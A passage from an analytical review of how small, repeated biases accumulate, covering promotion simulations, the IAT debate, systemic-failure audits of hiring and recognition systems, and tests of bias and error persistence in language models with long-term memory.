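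Meldgin and colleagues conclude that developing talent and recognising high performers might do more for women's representation at the top than programmes to reduce bias in evaluations. That doesn't follow if the difference in spread is itself a bias. Managers who rarely give women the very top mark would narrow the spread of women's ratings, regardless of how the women performed. Persuading those managers to recognise outstanding women would then be reducing bias. A simulation that starts from the ratings can't show whether the narrower spread comes from the women's performance or from how managers rated it.

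### A company in which the bias repeats

A later model, from *Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021), applies the bias to every piece of work. It keeps the eight levels and the random departures of 15% per round, but replaces the single performance score with a running total called promotability. Employees do one project per turn, alone or in pairs, and each project succeeds or fails with equal probability. A success adds about 10 points to an employee's promotability and a failure subtracts about 10. After every 24 turns, the company promotes the people with the highest totals.

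The researchers then added six biases, each with some support in studies of real workplaces. Under the first four, women gain slightly less credit than men for successes and lose slightly more for failures, both on their own projects and in teams with men. Under the fifth, one woman in ten sometimes complains about the unfairness and loses a tenth of her credit when she does. Under the sixth, women need 20% more successes than comparable men to qualify for "stretch" projects, which are worth three times as much as ordinary ones.

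On ordinary projects, the bias is 0.3 points out of 10, the 3% usually quoted in descriptions of the model. Credit for a success has a standard deviation of 1 point, so this is also a standardized difference (d) of 0.3, or 2.2% of the variance. The 3% would have been different if the researchers had made an average project worth 20 points instead of 10, so they set the bias as a share of variance, which they could compare with earlier studies.

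The consequences grow for the reason that a grading model's consistent bias eventually outweighs its random errors. After 24 projects, a woman is 7.2 points behind where an equally lucky man would be, but luck alone typically moves a person's total by about 49 points in either direction, so the bias is hard to see. After 480 projects, or 20 promotion rounds, she is 144 points behind while the effect of luck has only grown to about 219 points. The gap has gone from 0.15 to 0.66 standard deviations, although no single project has become more unfair. (This leaves out stretch projects and assumes that every project is one where the bias applies. Only about 4% of a starting group would still be at the company after 20 rounds, but people at the top tend to be the ones who stayed.)

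Men and women were equally common at every level without the biases, but men held 84% of the top positions when all six were present. The women who reached the top had better records than the men at that level, because they had needed more successes to get there.

Du and colleagues also ran the biases one at a time, and found that small, frequent ones had more effect than large, rare ones. The bias in stretch projects changed who reached the top level, but it was too infrequent to reshape the other levels. This result depends on how often each kind of project comes up in the model, where ordinary projects come every turn and stretch projects come every twelfth turn, for about a tenth of employees. The researchers knew of no evidence that could determine most such settings. They generally found the same pattern when they varied them, but nobody has shown that biased treatment occurs in these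 proportions in real offices.

#### Careers in NormCorp

In *This Is How Everyday Sexism Could Stop You From Getting That Promotion*, Nordell (2021) presented the model to newspaper readers as a company called NormCorp, which reviewed employees' performance twice a year for ten years. One simulated employee, "Jenelle", needed 17 reviews and 208 successful projects to become an executive, while another, "William", needed eight reviews and half as many successes.

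The contrast between Jenelle and William is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. At 24 projects per review, Jenelle did about 408 projects and succeeded in 51% of them, while William did about 192 and succeeded in 54%. She had twice as many successes mainly because she had worked there twice as long. Success in this model is a coin toss, so William was also slightly luckier. Comparing two careers can't separate bias from luck, so the evidence has to come from the average over many runs of the simulation.

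Nordell also reports that when the undervaluing rises from 3% to 5%, half as many women reach level 7 and women hold only 2% of the top positions. The article calls this a tiny increase in bias. But if 5% converts in the same way as 3%, gender explains about 5.9% of the variance in credit, nearly three times as much as at 3%. That is above the 1% to 5% range that Du and colleagues cite from a review of hiring decisions.

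#### When the outcome changes the bias

In a further version, the size of the bias depends on who already holds the jobs one level up. Studies of several workplaces have found more bias against women where there are more men, and Du and colleagues turned this into a feedback loop. At each level,

bias = w × internal norm + (1 − w) × societal norm

internal norm = societal norm × (P − 0.5) / (E − 0.5)

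P is the share of men one level up, E is the share that society expects to see there, and w is how much the company's own norms count compared with society's. If E is 80%, w is 0.5, and 65% of the people one level up are men, the bias is three quarters of society's. As that share of men rises to 80%, the bias rises to equal society's, and even fewer women get promoted.

The simulated company ran quotas for six promotion rounds, in some runs aiming for 70% women at every level above entry level. Women's representation rose, then fell again after the quotas ended, unless the researchers gave societal norms no weight. The same equations explain the decline. When there are equal numbers of men and women one level up, the internal norm is zero, but the societal part remains, so the bias is still half of society's. This result is a reason for caution about short programmes, but it is also close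 to being built into the model, because nothing the company does can change what society thinks.

Two of the conditions that Meldgin and colleagues identified apply less strongly here. The gap between men and women doesn't have to stay constant, since it builds up by itself, and large differences appear within 20 rounds. Departures are still assumed to be random. Nordell acknowledges that the model leaves out women who quit because of bias, such as the computer scientist Lenore Blum, who resigned from Carnegie Mellon University in 2018 after what she described as a series of subtle slights. Including them could worsen the shortage of women at the top, though Robison-Cox and colleagues found that higher attrition among women did not have a strong effect by itself.

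### Repeated applications for jobs

Bias repeats differently in hiring, because the same person may apply to many unconnected employers. In *Bias in context*, Hardy, Tey and colleagues (2022) modelled how biased evaluations affect who gets hired, across a wide range of scenarios and with diversity-oriented measures in place. The team, which included Richard Martell, who led the 1996 simulation, concluded that small biases in hiring evaluations have big consequences.

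Suppose, for example, that each employer hires the best tenth of its applicants, that half the applicants are women, and that evaluators rate women 0.2 standard deviations too low. A man then has an 11.7% chance of getting each job, and a woman 8.3%. An employer who hired ten people would expect to hire about six men and four women, a split that could easily be chance. But a man would need 8.5 applications on average to get an offer, while a woman would need about 12, or roughly 40% more. No single employer's hiring record would reveal this difference.

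The calculation assumes that every employer has the same bias and that chance affects each application independently. If half the employers overrated women by as much as the others underrated them, women and men would need about the same number of applications.

### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists' argument about the Implicit Association Test (IAT) centres on whether consistent biases of this kind exist. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories. Its designers use the differences in speed to infer associations that people may not admit to, such as between a racial group and something unpleasant. IAT scores are only weakly related to how people treat members of those groups. A 2013 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Oswald, Mitchell and three colleagues found that the test predicted discrimination poorly.

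Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied in 2015 that statistically small effects can have large consequences for society if they affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly. They supported this with thought experiments about how a weak relationship would add up outside the laboratory. The promotion simulations are the same kind of argument, and they show that it is coherent, so it is a mistake to dismiss a bias just because it explains 1% of the variance.

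Oswald and colleagues replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, whose subtitle describes the effects as small and "of unknown societal significance". They point out that all the meta-analyses, including the one by Greenwald and colleagues, found that IAT scores explain at most a small part of the variance in discriminatory behaviour in controlled laboratory settings. The thought experiments extend these effects to noisy real-world settings, using assumptions that Oswald and colleagues consider untested and arguably untenable. Oswald and Mitchell later worked on the 2024 replication of the promotion model, which involves the same disagreement.

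A correlation between test scores and behaviour describes differences between the people who judge, while accumulation depends on what happens to the person they judge. If every manager in a company rated women exactly 0.2 standard deviations too low, no test could predict which managers discriminate more, because they would all discriminate equally. The correlation would be zero, yet women would lose a little in every round. If instead half the managers underrated women by 0.2 standard deviations and half overrated them by the same amount, a good test could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, but the errors would roughly cancel out for a woman who worked under many of them.

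So the strength of a correlation doesn't prove whether cumulative harm is small or large. To do the multiplication that Greenwald and colleagues had in mind, one also needs to know the average bias and whether the same people encounter it repeatedly. Oswald and colleagues seem right on the narrower point that the laboratory correlations didn't provide either piece of information.

### Whether real companies fit the assumptions

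The simulations show that if promotion is highly selective and ratings consistently favour men by a small amount, women will be scarce at the top even when no single decision looks seriously unfair. They don't show that this is why women are scarce at the top of any actual company, because the bias is one of their assumptions.

Data on real ratings partly support the models' assumptions. *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions* (2026) analysed the appraisals of 20,199 employees at a multinational wholesale company. Men received higher ratings for both performance and potential, though the researchers call the differences small to negligible. This matches the small gap in men's favour that the models assume, but the 1996 result also needs the gap to be constant. At this company, it varied with the mix of men and women in a department,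 and partly with the manager's gender. An employee who changes departments may therefore face a much smaller disadvantage or a larger one.

The same study found that ratings had a similar relationship to promotion for men and women. This is evidence against an extra penalty in promotion decisions, but not against the models, in which the company always promotes by score and the harm comes from the scores. To tell whether the small gap in ratings is an error, researchers would need a measure of the employees' work that doesn't come from the managers who rated them.

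Other evidence suggests that a gap at the top may not require small biases to accumulate. Valian describes a study of postdoctoral fellowships that Sweden's Medical Research Council awarded in 1995. Women were 46% of the applicants but received 20% of the fellowships. A woman needed 100 or more "impact points", a measure based on publications, to get the same competence rating as a man with 40 or fewer. If careers contain a few decisions with a bias this large, a model with only small biases could match the final share of women and still be wrong about the cause.

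Robison-Cox and colleagues tested several causes side by side in simulated companies of 757, 3,578 and 27,531 managers. Even with their stronger rating bias of 5%, women's share of the upper levels stayed above the researchers' target of 17%. They then separated "line" jobs, which run the main business, from "staff" jobs, which support it. This separation alone reduced the share of female chief executives to between 25% and 30%, and adding the 5% bias reduced it to between 5% and 10%.

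Biased ratings were still the strongest single cause in those simulations. But different mixtures of causes can produce similar numbers of women at the top, so a realistic final number is weak evidence for any one of them. This includes the result from the model by Du and colleagues, in which men held 84% of top positions, similar to many large firms. How people reach the top is more informative than the final share. A model in which small biases build up predicts that women's disadvantage should grow steadily with time served, and that women who reach senior posts should have better records than their male colleagues. Researchers could test those predictions by tracking ratings, promotions and departures for the same employees over many years.

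## Audits that follow one person across many decisions

An auditor can check whether errors keep falling on the same people by giving one person's case to several AI systems and counting how many get it wrong. This avoids having to follow anyone for decades. It works well for studying people who apply to many employers or try one voice assistant after another, but it reveals much less about someone who uses a single product every day for a year.

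### The systemic failure ratio

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, define a *systemic failure* as a case in which every system a person deals with fails them. A failure can be a wrong answer or, where no right answer exists to check against, a rejection. Inaccurate systems will sometimes all fail the same person by chance, so the measure divides the observed rate by the rate that independent failures would produce:

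systemic failure ratio = share of people whom every system fails / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k systems. A ratio of 0 means nobody experiences systemic failure, 1 means it happens as often as expected by chance, and a ratio above 1 means the systems tend to fail the same people.

Suppose three screening models each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of applicants, or one in 1,000, will be wrongly rejected by all three. If an audit finds that the rate is actually 3%, or 30 in 1,000, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 30. Auditing each model separately would not reveal the difference, because each model's error rate is 10% in both cases. In the worst case, all three wrongly reject the same people, which gives a rate of 10% and a ratio of 100.

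That maximum depends on how accurate the models are. If three models each fail half the time, the ratio can't exceed 4 (0.5 divided by 0.125), even if they always fail together. Like the within-person correlation, the ratio measures how much errors cluster, but a high value may partly reflect how rarely accurate systems would fail together by chance. An auditor should report the observed rate alongside the ratio.

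In one of the paper's experiments, models used US census data to predict whether people had a job, what their income was relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The ratio for individuals was consistently higher than the ratio for racial groups, which stayed close to 1. An audit that compared only racial groups would have found almost nothing, although the models repeatedly failed some of the same individuals.

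Bommasani and colleagues expected systems with shared components to fail the same people more often. Shared training data generally had this effect. Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks) gave mixed results. In the image experiments, the models trained from scratch had the highest ratios.

### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to services from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It used records of how three services per task answered eleven standard test sets between 2020 and 2022. On every set, all three services failed the same items more often than expected by chance. The table shows four of the sets, with expected rates and ratios calculated from the published failure rates.

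| Test set | Failure rates of the three services | All three fail, expected | All three fail, observed | Ratio | Share of the best service's failures that the others also failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
| Spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 | 53% |
| Emotions in faces | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4.1 | 42% |
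| Film reviews | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 | 32% |

The ratio for spoken commands is very large mainly because the services made so few mistakes that their mistakes would almost never have coincided by chance. The last column is easier to compare. On both speech sets, all three services failed on more than half of the recordings that the best service got wrong, so switching products would usually not have helped.

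Better models didn't help these cases much either. When one service improved from one year to the next, items that both other services had failed accounted for only 10% of its improvement on average, though they made up 27% of the items it could have fixed. On one set of Chinese-language reviews, Amazon's service fixed 78 of these items and newly failed 78 others.

Toups and colleagues found that differences in difficulty between items explain only part of the pattern. For difficulty alone to fit the data, about a quarter of items would have to be about 3.5 times as hard as the average. All three services also failed on some pictures of faces that human labellers found unambiguous. People also tend to make mistakes on the same items. When two dermatologists and two models judged 656 photographs of skin lesions, the dermatologists' mistakes coincided more than the models' did, but only the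 models failed together more often on darker skin.

The units in this audit are recordings, photographs and texts, so a 1% rate of systemic failure on spoken commands could mean that a few speakers can't use any service, or that everyone occasionally mumbles a command that no service understands. Toups acknowledged in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that the team could not trace how the failures affected people's lives, because companies don't disclose where they use these services.

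### Three million job applicants

Newer work studies actual people instead of test items. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained data on 3.4 million applicants and their 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, whose software screened candidates for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for each position turned the results into a recommendation. The software advised against 41.8% of applications, which the researchers think employers very probably rejected.

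Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate, about 3% would have got none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got none, compared with the well under 1% expected from independent decisions.

The figure for ten positions is based on very few people. About 84% of applicants applied only once, and just 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% of them is about 21 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because 35,712 people submitted four, and roughly 3,600 of them had no success with any.

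Part of the cause is that the company stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so an applicant who did badly once took the same results to every employer during that time. In 42 cases, employers also shared the same model. But the models still differed enough that every applicant was recommended by some of them. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied to the sorts of jobs that similar applicants chose, each person had to send 25 applications to bring the rate of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

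For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may come from having one vendor assess everybody. But the comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists made their invented applicants about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Employers who judged real applicants independently but well would also tend to reject the same ones. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell whether the repeated rejections were errors.

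The data also show that pooling positions can hide a disparity. Across all positions, the recommendation rate for Black applicants was about 90% of the rate for white applicants, well above the 80% level below which US regulators may investigate. But 10.6% of positions fell below that level for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

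### Agreement about merit and agreement about bias

Language models now screen résumés, and different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may get worse as models improve. In the paper's simulated job market, each of 20 employers picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. But all the employers were filling the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for it.

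In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found a way to separate the two explanations. They repeatedly asked ten models to choose which of two invented candidates to interview, changing one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age while keeping the qualifications the same. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival most of the time. If each model's preference had been a coin toss, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded.

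The systemic exclusion rate was 5.6% among base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 17.3% after post-training, the later stage that teaches models to follow instructions. Most of this increase probably reflects agreement about qualifications, since post-trained models paid more attention to how well a candidate fitted the job. But qualifications can't explain why the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of candidates who appeared to be over 45 and only 14.5% of those who appeared to be under 35. An auditor can attribute only this 5.6-point gap to a shared bias. The gap is a modest part of the total, which is a good reason not to treat the whole 17.3% as harm.

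### Is it worse if everyone uses the same algorithm?

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*, and its opposite polyculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt the usual objection to monoculture, that a person who scores poorly on the shared algorithm will be shut out everywhere. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will end up without a job however the employers choose. A candidate rejected by one employer may still be hired by the next, because the first employer's favourite is no longer available and the runner-up moves to the top of the list. Critics who predict more exclusion under monoculture have assumed that employers hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, which means there are more jobs under polyculture.

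Hedden and Raghavan make a similar argument about social groups. Which arrangement is more likely to exclude a whole group depends on the algorithms' biases. It seems more likely that one algorithm is biased against a group than that 90 different ones all are, but people can lose out under polyculture without being at the bottom of any list. Someone whom all 90 employers rank second may never be hired if each employer has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture would be worse if every available algorithm were extremely biased against some group.

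The arithmetic about jobs is right, and *Picking on the Same Person* had already acknowledged that some candidates must fail everywhere when there are more candidates than openings. The exclusion rates from the hiring audits therefore can't be used to forecast unemployment. Some people also gain from monoculture. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, with 60 applicants and 30 employers with one vacancy each, the applicants who were hired got employers they liked better when every employer used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from.

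For cumulative harm, however, it matters whether the same ten people are left without work again the following year. Suppose the jobs last a year and everyone reapplies for ten years. Any system then produces a total of 100 person-years without work. Under a single ranking that never changes, the same ten people are out of work for all ten years, whereas if the selection is random each year, the average person is out of work for one year and hardly anyone for five.

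Hedden and Raghavan reply to this version of the objection that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance. They also show that polyculture can keep rejecting the same person. Suppose one employer ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The employers hire A and C, and B has no job. If both rankings reverse the next year, B still has no job. Diverse algorithms might also agree on the same people every year because they are all accurate.

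So theory doesn't settle the question, and the reply depends on how quickly real systems update their assessments of a person. At pymetrics, the underlying game results could stay fixed for most of a year, long enough to matter to someone looking for work. No audit has followed the same applicants for several years under both arrangements.

Their argument also doesn't carry over to misrecognition. Jobs are limited in number, but a speech recogniser can learn to understand one more person without ceasing to understand another. If all voice assistants fail the same speakers, those speakers lose something that better or more varied systems could have given them without making anyone else worse off. The objection to monoculture is therefore stronger for voice assistants than for hiring, where most of the debate has taken place.

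### An atlas of everyday choices

Hiring audits examine decisions that people know are important. AI agents that book appointments, shop and send messages for a user also make many small choices that few people would think to audit. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in these choices in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They took everyday activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had a language model, GPT-5.4, write a scenario with two reasonable options for each activity. The model then played 20 invented people from each group, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, and chose an option for each person.

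The resulting collection contains 506 scenarios in which choices differed significantly between groups. Some tendencies recurred in unrelated scenarios. In 20 scenarios that offered a formal or an informal channel, such as reserving a childcare place through a website or by texting the provider, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian personas. The difference was in this direction in 15 of the 20 scenarios.

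An agent that made 20 such choices for one person at those rates would use a formal channel about 8 times instead of 11 or 12. Alexander and colleagues suggest that the effects could add up, though they did not test this. An agent might phone a clinic instead of booking online, text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, and speak to a police officer instead of opening a numbered case. The user would then have fewer records to support a later refund, appeal or complaint.

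The atlas can't show how common such biases are, because the researchers designed its method to find them. They discarded scenarios without a clear difference and let the model try again up to three times. With four attempts at a 5% significance test, a pairing of activity and group characteristic with no real disparity could have up to a 19% chance of being included by luck. Luck can't explain most of the collection, since two other models ordered the groups' choices the same way in more than 92% of the 306 scenarios the team re-ran.

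But the other models received the same invented people, whose personalities and preferences a language model had written. If that model wrote that Native American characters preferred dealing with people face to face, any model that played them faithfully would avoid online forms. Some of the stereotyping may therefore come from the character descriptions. A real agent would instead draw on its user's past requests, and might make such assumptions more or less often.

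### Single decisions about selection and pay

Rozado (2026) found much smaller disparities in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, which didn't select for them. Rozado had 20 language models choose between two people in situations such as promotions, mortgages and evictions. Each pair appeared twice with the demographic labels swapped, so differences in the documents cancelled out. Ethnicity made almost no difference to favourable outcomes (Cramér's V of 0.035, on a scale from 0 to 1), and selection rates became roughly equal when Rozado removed the explicit ethnicity label. Gender mattered somewhat more, with women receiving 56.4% of favourable decisions.

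This result doesn't contradict the atlas, which collected scenarios because they showed a difference, while Rozado reported every scenario tested. Rozado's result is good evidence against large ethnic bias in choices of this kind. But the 56.4% could mean that every woman has a slight advantage every time. It could also mean that gender decides about one pair in eight, perhaps those in which the candidates are otherwise well matched, and has no effect on the rest. In that case, a man who usually faces closely matched rivals would lose far more often than the average suggests.

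An audit of repeated decisions would send the same candidates through many choices and record each candidate's results separately. This would show whether a small bias repeatedly disadvantages the same person. In Rozado's experiment, the candidate listed first won 57.2% of the time, a slightly larger effect than gender had. Shuffling the list each time would spread this advantage evenly, but in an alphabetical list, someone called Young would nearly always come second. Young would then win about 9 of 20 comparisons instead of 10, while someone called Adams would win about 11.

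Pay advice to men and women is the clearest recent example of a consistent difference. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four language models 80,000 times what salary a job candidate should aim for, varying only the candidate's name and pronouns. All four models gave women lower targets. The average gap was smallest with Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. In standard deviations, the gaps ran from 0.14 to 0.56. The models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men.

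Every model gives women lower figures than men, so a woman who asks a second model will probably get another low figure. She is unlikely to notice, since she never sees what the model would have told a man. The experiment doesn't establish which figure is right, so we can't tell from it whether the models undervalue women, overvalue men or do both.

One piece of bad advice about a starting salary can lower a person's pay for years, because raises are usually percentages of current pay. If a woman followed the advice, the employer agreed and everyone got raises of 3% a year, the gap would total about $18,000 over ten years with the Llama model and $182,000 with the Claude model. These are upper estimates, since people don't always follow advice and employers don't always pay what candidates ask. Every query in the experiment was independent, and no simulated user returned for advice on a second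 job. Born and colleagues say that showing a cumulative effect would require evidence on what people do with the advice and what happens to them over time.

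## Tests of models that remember earlier interactions

Born and colleagues asked a model each salary question without giving it any record of the others. But according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), conversational assistants increasingly keep information about a user from one session to the next. This saves people from repeating themselves, but it also lets a mistake carry over into later conversations.

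*Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes three steps that memory systems share. The system extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the same user writes again, and inserts them into the text that the model reads before it replies. A single error saved in a note can therefore cause many later errors for the same user. For example, if an assistant mishears "Anya" as "Anna" and saves the wrong name, it may keep writing "Anna" in the emails it drafts for that user, even if it hears the name correctly from then on.

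Accurate notes can also concentrate errors on particular people. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave models stored facts about a user, then tested them on questions about emotions. The correct answers didn't depend on who was asking, but the paper reports that the stored facts shifted the models' reasoning in ways that favoured privileged users over disadvantaged ones.

### Following one error through memory

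Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, traced what happens after a single wrong reply. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns about things like a person's preferences, plans and routines, with a language model playing the user. In the third turn, they replaced the tested model's reply with either a correct statement or a false one in nearly the same words. A false reply can affect later turns if the system saves it or if the user bases the next question on it. The researchers ran four versions of each conversation, allowing neither of these routes, only the first, only the second, or both.

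One turn after the error, replies that repeated or relied on it were 58 percentage points more common than in the error-free version for one model, and 64 points for the other. Twelve turns after the error, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each turn, the carry-over factor would be about 0.8 per turn.

But the error lasted longer than the ordinary replies suggested. It often remained in memory after it had disappeared from the conversation, and a direct question about the fact could bring it back. The error gradually dropped out of memory when the system rewrote its notes after every turn, but it stayed when the system stored each exchange as a separate entry.

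Restoring the correct memory a few turns later removed 70% of the remaining effect, while correcting only the conversation removed 28%. Doing both removed 98%. The models were small. The researchers kept only the conversations in which the system had saved the error, so the experiment shows the effect of saved errors but not how often errors are saved.

An error also does less damage if the memory contains the right answer somewhere else. In *MemDoctor* (2026), 80% of the distortions that researchers planted in a system's memory were still there at the end of the dialogue. These distortions raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when nothing else supported the correct answer, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images did. One note with the wrong name may hardly affect a person whose name appears correctly in a dozen others, but it would affect a new user.

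### Snapshots and fixed probes

To find out whether a system gets worse as its memory fills, researchers test it at several points in its history:

1. They feed the system a stream of interactions and let it save what it normally would.
2. At set points, such as every 20 turns, they freeze the memory.
3. They put the same probes to each frozen memory. A *probe* is a fixed test question that shows whether the system's behaviour has changed.
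4. They keep the probes and answers out of the memory, then continue the stream.
5. They compare the answers from different points, ideally also with answers from the same model without any memory.

The fourth step keeps test questions out of the history that the test is meant to measure. If researchers saved 40 test questions to the model's memory after every 200 interactions, those questions would make up a sixth of the memory.

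Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Remembering More, Risking More* why the probes have to stay the same. They had an email assistant work through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. The messages ran from January 2000 to August 2001, as email volume surged and the topics became more sensitive. The total number of unsafe replies kept rising, but it also rose for an assistant with no memory. A running total can't fall, so a rise in it is weak evidence of a growing problem. Fixed probes are as difficult at the end as at the beginning, so a change in the answers must come from the memory or from chance.

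The correct answer to a question can change over time, for example when a user moves house. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) therefore marks each answer against what was true at that point in the history. It also checks whether the correct fact is in the system's memory, which distinguishes a system that has lost the new address from one that has it but uses the old one.

A longer history also gives the model more text to read, which can affect its answers whatever the text says. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by comparing a real coding session with meaningless filler of the same length. At several points they asked the model unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. After the real session, 17 of 23 models moved away from their usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale, for instance by naming a favourite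 instead of saying they had none.

This change had often happened by the first measurement and didn't grow steadily afterwards. If the researchers had tested only a fresh model and one at the end of the session, they could have mistaken a sudden change for a gradual one. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the change wasn't specific to one user's history.

### Planted bias in long-term memory

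*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) applied the snapshot method to social bias. The test has 3,776 decision scenarios in nine domains: race, gender, socioeconomic status, age, nationality, religion, sexual orientation, disability and appearance. A model might have to place a worker's salary on a scale from 0 to 100, or score someone's fit with a team. Matching scenarios describe the same qualifications and change only the person's group.

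The researchers combined six models with three memory systems (Mem0, LangMem and Letta) and simulated 100 turns with each combination. The user asked academic questions. In up to 30% of the turns, another model had rewritten the question so that the user revealed a prejudice in passing, for example by complaining that an older colleague couldn't learn a new tool. The researchers ran the bias test at the start and after every 20 turns, without saving the answers.

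Their measure is the spread of the groups' average scores:

spread = √{[(m₁ − m)² + (m₂ − m)² + … + (mₖ − m)²] / k}

Here m₁ to mₖ are the average scores of the k groups in a domain, and m is the mean of those averages. The paper calls this measure of spread "Generalized Bias Variance", though the square root makes it a standard deviation. Before any conversation, one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave average scores of 56.2 to Asian, 51.5 to white, 42.3 to Hispanic and 39.0 to Black people in the scenarios about race. The mean is 47.3 and the spread is 6.9. A spread of 0 would mean that all four groups had the same average.

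The table shows how much the spread grew over 80 turns when 30% of the messages contained planted bias. The last column shows the growth when a separate model without memory checked the stored material and attached a warning naming any bias it found.

| Model and memory system | Growth in spread | Growth with tagged memories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | 5.65 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | 2.31 | 1.05 |
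| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | 1.72 | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 3, Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 3, LangMem | 2.43 | 1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 3, Letta | 0.23 | 0.12 |

With only two groups, a growth of 5.65 would mean the gap between them had widened by about 11 points out of 100. Ma and colleagues found that closed commercial models such as GPT-5-mini stayed fairly stable, while the larger open models absorbed more of the user's prejudice. The memory system also matters, since with Mem0 DeepSeek's spread grew nearly eight times as much as Claude's, but with LangMem it grew slightly less than Claude's.

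Tagging cut the growth roughly in half, but only with a capable checker. When the small model Llama-3.2-3B did the checking, DeepSeek's growth with Mem0 rose to 6.25. A fixed instruction to ignore prejudice helped less than tagging with a capable checker, partly because models often overcompensated in favour of marginalised groups. Overcompensation also increases the measured spread, which does not depend on which group gains.

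The researchers also planted one kind of bias at a time and looked for changes in the other eight domains. Bias increased in 70.19% of these comparisons. Random changes would have produced increases in about half, so bias does seem to spill over into other domains, although this percentage doesn't show how large the effect was. Age was an exception, as stories about slow older workers often reduced the other biases, perhaps because they led the model to concentrate on efficiency.

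The experiment shows that a model can pick up prejudice from a user and apply it to other people. It doesn't show a model's own small errors compounding, because the growth in the table followed about 24 prejudiced stories the researchers had planted. The harm would also fall on people other than the user. If a manager's AI assistant picked up the manager's prejudice, a job applicant might encounter it once, but an employee the manager reviews every year would be undervalued repeatedly.

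### Unsafe replies as ordinary memories accumulate

Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted no prejudice and simulated no attacks. They created about 4,000 routine interactions for an assistant at a medical practice and another 4,000 for one at a university registrar's office, and also used real Enron mailboxes. After every 200 interactions, they put 40 probes to assistants with eight different memory designs. They blamed memory for a violation if the reply was unsafe, the same model's reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the system had retrieved. The violation rate then depends on exposure:

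q(ℓ) = probes with a memory-induced violation after ℓ interactions / all probes

Several of the reported violations are misrecognition in the sense used here. The registrar's assistant told a student about to graduate that 75 credits remained, probably because it had mixed in another student's record. Another assistant kept using an old postcode even though the current email thread contained the correction.

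The rate generally rose with exposure. In the two synthetic offices, it reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that searched the whole history for related material, but often stayed at 0.1 to 0.2 for a design that retrieved only the latest items. Rates were lower for the Enron mailboxes. Most of the growth remained when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so it came mainly from the amount stored rather than the order of events. In an office, this exposure also comes from other people, so a new patient's first email may go to an assistant that has already stored thousands of messages about everyone else.

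#### The base set and the hard set

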